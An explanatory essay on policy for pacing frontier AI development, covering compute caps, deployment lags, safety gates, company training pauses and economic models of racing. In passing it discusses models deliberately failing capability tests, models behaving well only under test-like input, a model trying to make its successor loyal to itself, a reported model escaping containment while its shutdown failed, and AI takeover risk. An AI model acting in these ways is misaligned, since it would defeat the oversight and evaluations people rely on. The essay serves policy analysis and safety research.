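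The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially, according to details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The AI Futures Project's August proposal suggested nine months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a later post from the same group, suggests six months as one possible stopgap. The table shows when researchers could start using a model that finished training on March 1.

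| Proposal | Length of wait | First use in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | April 30 to May 30 |
| Westover | 6 months | September 1 |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | December 1 |

The length of the wait matters because, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) If a company finished a new model every two months, a 60-day lag would leave its researchers about one model behind, and a nine-month lag would leave them four or five behind.

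A lag also has a bigger effect when AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far worse than a new one. When progress is slow, the older model is nearly as good, and the company loses little by using it. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since they would expect the rule to change little. The lag also postpones the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research, or to train the next model to share its goals instead of its developer's.

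The rule would give companies less reason to keep new models to themselves. At the moment, a company can gain by withholding its best model and using it to get further ahead. With a lag, the company couldn't use the model for research for months, so it may as well sell it. Customers would then have each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, which would give outsiders more time to find the model's problems.

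The simplest way to evade the rule is to call capability research something else. Companies need to test a new model before they sell it, and most proposals would also let them use it for some safety work. A company could describe an experiment as a safety test and use what it learns to improve the next model. The AI Futures Project says auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another possibility is to allow AI help with safety research only when the company publishes the work.

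Companies could also improve their models in small steps. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so ten small upgrades might avoid a wait that one big upgrade would trigger. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. California's SB 27 bill would count the waiting period from the last change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

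A stricter version is a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a fixed capability level for AI research. Westover suggests banning research use of any model made after January 2026. A lag delays improvements in the models available for research by several months, while a freeze stops those improvements, so the models used for research would fall further and further behind those on sale.

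A compute cap slows AI progress from the start, while a deployment lag allows faster progress at first and slows it more later. The AI Futures Project concedes that capping compute at a fixed share gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels. It would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits, but they say they may well change their minds.

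### Adjusting the limits to measured progress

A government that sets a 70% customer share or a nine-month lag is guessing how much it will slow AI down. A company might find a much more efficient training method and advance just as quickly with fewer chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' models, including internal ones, and adjust the limits.

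It suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general capability, with some private tests and perhaps more focus on risky skills such as AI research. Suppose the government wanted scores to rise by no more than 5 points every three months, but they rose by 8. It could raise the customer share from 70% to 72%, leaving 3% for capability research instead of 5%. If scores rose by only 2 points, it could relax the rule. This would come closer to a real speed limit because the government would be responding to progress itself.

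But measurement would then become a problem again. Companies normally want high capability scores, but here a high score could reduce the compute they are allowed to use for research, so they would have a reason to make their models fail tests on purpose. Doing this would be awkward with a model they were advertising to customers as highly capable, but companies don't advertise models that they keep for internal use.

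The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks to see whether it had been hiding its ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the company had trained the model to fail. This seems plausible for deliberate cheating by a company, since many employees would probably have to know. A model that hides its ability without the company intending it would be harder to catch, because there might be no suspicious instructions or training records to find.

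### Safety gates

The fourth option limits risk instead of computing power or speed. The government would appoint several outside organisations to estimate how much risk each company will create over a coming period, and their staff would have employee-level access to the company. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and each company would have to keep its average below a ceiling. The estimates have to look ahead because waiting for a catastrophe would leave it too late to correct the mistake.

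The AI Futures Project gives an existential risk of 1% a month as an example. Existential risk here means the risk that humanity permanently loses control of its future or dies out. The chance of getting through one month safely would be 99%, so the risk over a year would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

That is for one company. If three companies each ran a risk of 1% a month, and the risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 30% after a year and 40% after 17 months.

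The group chose the number by asking what the US could achieve alone. In its example, going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the gate would lower this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. A 40% risk spread across three companies is roughly 1% a month each. The group accepts that this is enormously high. US aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, for a far worse outcome. The group adds that 1% is an average, so the ceiling might have to be higher in the later, more dangerous months. It also expects that staying below even 1% could be extremely difficult.

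A gate lets a company that can show its models are safe train them as fast and with as many chips as it likes. A company whose risk the assessors put at 3% a month has to slow down or make its work safer. A safety method that brings the risk below 1% is therefore worth as much to that company as the months of progress it would otherwise lose. Companies might even want to agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because these would lower every company's risk.

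A compute cap gives companies no such reward. For example, if a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, a slower schedule helps only a little. The company should stop using that model until it has fixed the problem, and a gate gives it a reason to do so. This is why the AI Futures Project thought in August that a well-run gate would be the best of the four options.

A gate therefore combines the two proposals, because a company needs a good safety result to go faster. This gives the company an even stronger reason to optimise for that result. The gate also has all the weaknesses of safety scores, including that a model can behave well only when its input looks like a test.

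By November, Westover was arguing against relying on gates for now. He considers a version in which a company must make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors don't find it convincing, development stops until the company addresses their concerns. He has two main objections.

The first would apply even if the auditors could always tell whether using a model would cause direct harm, because other people might steal a model the company never used, or the methods for building it. Stopping only at the last moment is also risky. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than you expect. Slowing down now also does more to convince rivals than promising to stop later.

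The second is that, according to Westover, we don't know, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. He thinks the likely result is a kind of safetywashing, in which companies carry on dangerously but with official approval. A gate could also make companies less willing to run difficult tests, because a bad result might stop their work.

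The August proposal had conceded some of this. It said companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit applies to every company equally, and an auditor who ignored a violation would be easier to catch than one who made a biased judgement. The AI Futures Project also worried that gates might encourage companies to reduce immediate risks without doing enough long-term safety research.

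These objections are strongest against a gate used alone. A compute cap or lag could slow companies down while assessors learn to estimate risk. Westover recommends something similar, partly to develop a new science of risk assessment. Leicht wants all three types of pacing, used in sequence. Amodei wants a speed limit and a gate that lets the government block training or release when the risk is unacceptable. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power. He expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable, but trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

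### The if-then version

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a more cautious form of pacing in August 2026. The first step would be to identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies below the thresholds could carry on as normal. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff away from the risky research.

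A company could move chips from automated AI research to wider use of AI, which includes running existing models for customers and building new applications, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold. It could also move them to work that would make further automated research safer, such as improving the models themselves or helping society withstand their effects. For example, it might move chips from agents that design new models to defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Once those defences were good enough, it might be able to resume the research.

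A partial pacing regime is essentially an input limit that applies only after a trigger, and it could allow much faster progress than today's. IFP says pacing could prevent a jump in hacking ability like the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos from happening every day, while still allowing fast progress. A company near a threshold would have reason to stop just below it, or to divide one risky project into several that each looked harmless.

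The threshold might also help people who disagree about AI to make a deal. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress very much can accept a rule that applies only if it does. Someone who expects a sudden acceleration gets a rule that is ready in advance. To keep costs low if the danger turns out to be small, IFP says that policies adopted now should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
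- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI capabilities;
- be cheap or useful even if the risks never appear;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The fourth condition is hard to meet with incentives alone. If the incentive is too small, a careful company may accept it and slow down while a less careful one ignores it and pulls ahead. An incentive large enough to make every company slow down would work much like a rule.

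IFP says it doesn't know which research activities a pacing policy should cover, where the resources should go or how far the government should influence that choice. The evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI progress was mixed in August. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially. Having little time would be a particular problem for an if-then rule, because nothing slows down until someone notices that a company has passed the threshold.

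## How much time would partial pacing buy?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed part of their work since August 2026 without a law requiring it. Forecasters' estimates of how much Anthropic's latest steps will delay AI progress range from a few days to about a month.

### What the companies have slowed so far

OpenAI acted first, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and an unreleased model, Astra, seemed to be nearing the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical under its own rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its models behave as intended. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until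 engineers could move them to better isolated computers, and safety research got priority. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't quantify either. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small amount for a company of its size. The new monitoring may matter more in the long run. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so even after the pause ends, OpenAI can do only about 83% as much of that work with the same chips (1/1.2).

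According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones. The pause came at an awkward time, as OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and some investors were disappointed that its revenue trailed Anthropic's. That makes the pause look like a real sacrifice, although some people online suspected marketing or wondered whether other labs would now blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a pause made for safety from one made for these other reasons.

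The next pause covered more work. On September 20 a research model escaped a restricted training environment. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI announced later that week that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new one. During the pause it delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

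OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1 but barred the runs from the internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause evidently wasn't long enough for OpenAI to find every weakness.

Anthropic had paused some of its own training by early September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. At the end of November it went further in two ways:

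- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research and development continued.
- For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected the company to lose its lead.

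Some critics thought the steps were far too small, including Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided he should have said 85 instead of 50. Amodei had called the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

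### Why a six-week delay can cost two or three days

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is much shorter than the delay because pretraining is just one of the things that make models better. While it waits, the company can still run experiments, receive chips, gather data and train its existing models further with reinforcement learning. The January run will also use whatever the researchers have learned since November, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have.

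The company mostly loses the new model's help with research while it waits. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of research. (This is an invented illustration of how the answer can be so small, not the group's own calculation.)

The group's estimate comes from a computer model of recursive self-improvement. The inputs are uncertain, so the model gives a wide range of outcomes, and the quoted figure is the middle one. The estimate assumes that one pretraining run starts late while research and development continue. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It would be much too low if research couldn't advance without the new pretrained model, for instance because the old one had little left to gain from further training.

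The same problem affects a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In his data, perplexity has fallen much faster over the past year or so. Pachocki acknowledges that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limits would help, but less than other forms of pacing.

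### Delays that repeat

Lifland expects a 14-day wait to buy much more time than a six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the wait applies again to each new model. The table gives the available estimates. In it, full automation of AI research means AI that matches the best human researchers. The later milestones are AI that can do nearly all office work and then superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
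|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 5 months | no estimate |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock and the rest from Lifland. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they don't independently confirm each other because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

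An invented example shows how a 60-day wait can cause a 126-day delay. Suppose each new model would take people 12 months of research without AI. At the start, the newest model doubles the speed of research, and the one before it doesn't help at all. Each new model then doubles the speed again. The table compares how many months each model takes with no rule, with a two-month deployment lag, and with a compute cap that halves the speed of research.

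| | No rule | Two-month lag | Cap that halves speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st new model | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 2nd | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4th | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total | 11.6 | 16 | 23.3 |

In the first row, the lag means researchers get two months' work done in the first two months, then do the remaining ten months' work in five, at double speed, so the model takes seven months instead of six. The lag adds a similar delay to each later model. By the fifth model, a two-month lag has delayed progress by 4.4 months.

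The cap adds 11.6 months, but six of those come before the first new model is finished, when AI is at its weakest. The lag has more of its effect later. For the fifth model, it slows research more than the cap does, because the researchers are stuck with a much slower assistant. elifland and romeo have this pattern in mind when they recommend combining the cap and the lag.

The lag matters little if AI barely speeds up research. If each new model makes research only 5% faster than the last, going two months without the newest one delays research by about three days. The cap would still halve the speed of research, because even experiments designed without AI need chips.

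### Could a combined rule buy a year?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast AI-driven progress, by about a year. California's SB 27 would combine a cap with a deployment lag from April 2027. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might buy, "quite optimistically, a year or so".

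The time gained depends partly on how tight the cap is and how long the lag is, which the bill doesn't yet specify. It also depends on whether companies do their research with older models, as the rule intends, or find a way to use newer ones. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could turn to smaller models that the bill exempts, some of which may already be better than large models several months older.

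The start date may matter just as much. One member of the group has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers, and the others' medians fall later in 2027. On these forecasts, a rule starting in April would be in force for only a few weeks or months before research was fully automated. In the invented example, a cap that began after the second model would add 2.6 months instead of 11.6, because the slow early stages, where a cap adds the most time, would already be over.

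### How much does AI speed up research already?

All these estimates depend on how useful AI is to the people building it. That is hard to judge from outside, and the evidence IFP described in August was mixed. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 would require the largest developers to publish staff surveys covering how much AI helps with their work.

Even the share of research work that AI does is only a rough guide to the speed-up. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because somebody has to check the results and experiments still take time to run. It could also be larger if cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to try ideas that nobody had time for.

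The kind of work AI can do matters too. AI could do much of a researcher's routine work, such as running and monitoring experiments, but still be poor at coming up with new ideas, such as a better training method.

Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on running many experiments quickly may therefore expect AI to greatly speed up research before long. They should then expect a lag to constrain companies soon, and a cap to lose much of its value if lawmakers take another year to pass it. Someone who thinks progress is limited mainly by good ideas may expect the speed-up to come later. They should expect a lag to constrain companies little for now, and lawmakers to have more time to pass a cap before the fastest progress begins.

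But models are improving quickly, so a forecast based on how little AI contributes today could be out of date before a law took effect.

### Would progress rebound when the limits lift?

One objection to any slowdown is that progress may catch up afterwards. Companies would keep buying chips and planning experiments while the limits were in force, then run the delayed experiments as soon as the limits ended. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. If a regulator capped that share at 15% for a year and then removed the cap, the company could immediately have more than four times as much computing power for this research.

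The company wouldn't recover the whole year, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. But it would probably recover some of it, since it would have had a year to pick its best ideas and could learn from published safety research and from companies outside the rule. The jump could also be dangerous, because society would get less warning of each new capability than if progress had been steady.

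Leicht considers it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and later resume it from a worse position. He thinks pacing is different because governments can choose the speed, going faster when they are comfortable with security and slower when they aren't. But even a limit that never stops research completely can cause a rebound, so pacing only answers the objection if the government also relaxes the limit gradually. If it raised the company's research share by five percentage points every three months, getting from 15% back to 64% would take about two and a half years. For the same reason, the government could shorten a deployment lag by a few weeks at a time.

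Another option is to lift the limit when there is evidence of progress on safety, rather than on a fixed date. Pachocki suggested keeping perplexity limits until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A rebound would then at least start from a safer position. It is hard to choose a milestone that companies can't reach by gaming a test, particularly when each is waiting to use all its chips again.

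Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to set up a more durable slowdown to follow it, because they expect that the delay alone won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. A rebound is less of a concern if the next limit is ready before the first one ends. If the negotiations fail, though, the objection still applies in full.

### What would the time be used for?

OpenAI used its pauses mainly for engineering. It isolated risky jobs from the internet, attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of its training. It also devoted more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few weeks can bring real progress on this kind of work because the company has a list of known faults and engineers who know how to fix them.

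Understanding a model's goals well enough to trust it takes longer. Amodei hopes pacing will provide an extra year or two for this work, and says companies must make "wise use" of the time. Gould and Bostock say his current proposals would fall well short of that, estimating that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. But his plan would let a government agency lengthen the wait, so the 60 days could be a starting point.

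Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough for researchers, with AI helping them, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because it would delay AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

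Lifland and colleagues would use a year gained through SB 27 both for negotiations and for direct work, including safety research and finding ways to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Negotiations take calendar time, and more chips won't speed them up much. Safety research benefits from both time and chips, so companies could do more of it without slowing down.

In Gan's economic model, if going at full speed carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research would cut that risk to 14% without delaying any new capability. The safety work comes early in this plan so that its results are available before the most dangerous models arrive. These estimates are as uncertain as the model's others, but they suggest that a company should start shifting computing power to safety research before anyone has agreed to a slower pace. A lab that waited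 six weeks but did only the safety work it had already planned would gain much less.

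## Would competing developers keep to a slower pace?

A delay helps only if companies keep to it. Economists have modeled when competing developers would go slowly without being forced to. In these models, the answer depends mainly on how dangerous the developers think AI is, how much they gain by being ahead, and whether they can see what their rivals are doing.

These models go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, several teams race to build the first AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winning team either succeeds or causes a disaster, and disaster is more likely if it took fewer precautions. Each team also has a level of "enmity" towards the others. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

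In this model, more enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. More surprisingly, knowing the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, on a scale where giving up all precautions is worth 1 unit of capability. The paper's formulas then give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

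This seems to weaken the case for companies being more open, but the teams choose their precautions only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms respond to each other. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard (a chance of disaster per year) that may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns

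profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α is how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a firm values profit that comes a year later.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

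- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, then holds back until its rival catches up. If its lead is valuable enough, it races on.
- If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are already a little above it, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, they race.

The last rule exists because models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait slows the firms' growth and still leaves those models unsafe for years.

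Suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, g is 0.6 and r is 0.15, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. (These numbers are invented.) If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.30 − 0.20, or 10% a year, until a disaster. If both pace, profits grow by only 6% a year, but there is no risk. For firms that start level on the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − 0.06) and joint racing is worth 1/(r − 0.10 + hazard), so pacing is worth at least as much when the hazard is at least 0.04 a year. In general, the condition is

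hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This compares the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. The comparison alone doesn't show whether the firms would pace. To work that out, we need to find an equilibrium, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same.

| Hazard per year | General condition | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
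| Below 4% | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 4% to 12% | Between the two | Racing and pacing |
| Above 12% | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The 4% cutoff appears here too, but for a different reason. Below it, a firm that races gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so an agreement to pace would not hold. Above it, the prospect of setting off a race deters both firms from breaking the agreement, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

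But racing is also an equilibrium when the hazard is no higher than 12%. Suppose the leading firm is at the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed for a year, it ends up with 0.4 units less capability than if it had raced, which costs it about 12% of its later profits. In return, it avoids one year of risk, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 12%.

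Between 4% and 12%, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that trusts its rival to pace wants to pace too. A believable promise can therefore be enough to get both to pace.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in this middle region. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce an earlier model. Leaders can easily say they would support such a pause when nobody expects their competitors to pause.

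A risk that counts as "low" in this model may still be far too high for everyone else. At a hazard of 3% a year, both firms prefer racing because they count only their own lost profits, even though racing gives a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to keep to a slower pace.

In the example, at a hazard of 8%, two level firms would pause for up to about three years for safety to catch up. If catching up would take longer, even firms following the pacing strategy would race. That is discouraging if, as Lifland thinks, making superintelligence very safe would take many years.

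Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the cutoffs would fall from 4% and 12% to 1% and 3%. But firms can also cooperate in unsafe ways. Fudenberg and Koh show that in some cases, including this example at 8%, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing riskily and both do better than they would by pacing.

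### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed period and starts to produce profits and risk only when it is released. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

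The table uses their formula and the numbers from the example to show how long this hidden period can be before pacing breaks down.

| Hazard per year | Longest hidden period at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 4.5% | About 8 months |
| 5% | About 17 months |
| 8% | About 6.5 years |
| 12% or more | Any length |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing. The periods are long because profits in the example change slowly. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the periods would be a tenth as long, so 17 months would become about seven weeks.

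Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress before release. A deployment lag might also help, because it gives companies less reason to keep new models to themselves.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop permanently, where each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster. No such equilibrium exists when they see each other stop immediately. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When the firms have little trust that their rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

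At intermediate levels of trust, though, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, which may prevent them from stopping early. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster.

Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a company take more risks, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a company can also become willing to keep its commitments when it knows that its rival is doing so. An evaluator could try to encourage companies to keep their commitments without encouraging risk-taking by confirming that a company is within its limits, but not publishing how good its unreleased models are.

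### How much of the race is about winning?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, divides the motive to race into three parts. In its model, three labs each decide how much computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a lab to accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. A 1% reduction means this total falls by 0.01.

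| Reason to go faster | Reduction it demands for each month of delay |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| The other labs bear part of the extra risk | 0.50% |
| Arriving early helps to win the prize | 7.5% |
| All three together | about 8.3% |

If one rule slowed all three labs equally, only the first reason would remain, because no lab would gain a lead and the labs would take the full loss into account. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

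Gan derived the 7.5% rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then making the prize motive strong enough to produce that result. The calculation shows that, in the model, the other two reasons are too weak to explain so much racing. But real labs might race for reasons the model leaves out, such as believing that the danger is small, and the calculation would wrongly count these as part of the prize motive.

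The share of the reduction due to each cause also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize motive first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If labs already count the full risk they create, the risk starts at 33%, and removing the prize motive accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan assumed a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%, the average fell to 44%, so the labs' failure to count the full risk mattered more than the prize.

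One lab can reduce the risk a little by itself. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which rivals also slow down when one company credibly commits to more safety.

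But in the same model, firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, enough danger makes racing irrational. The result depends on whether a company can reduce the danger by holding back. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the company has little reason to slow down, however large the disaster.

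### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. The table shows the points for each round.

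| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | You get 1 | You get 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | You get 2.4 | You get 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end got 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

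The two main predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to gamble, which the researchers had measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. In a group that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The scoring may explain why even a maximum setback risk of 90% didn't deter people from choosing Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays safe in a nine-round race, a player who also always plays safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and gets about 99 points on average. Unlike players in this game, real companies rarely win everything by being slightly ahead.

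Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But a second analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable version of the first analysis, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

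The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after a round in which both had played safe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again than players who were behind.

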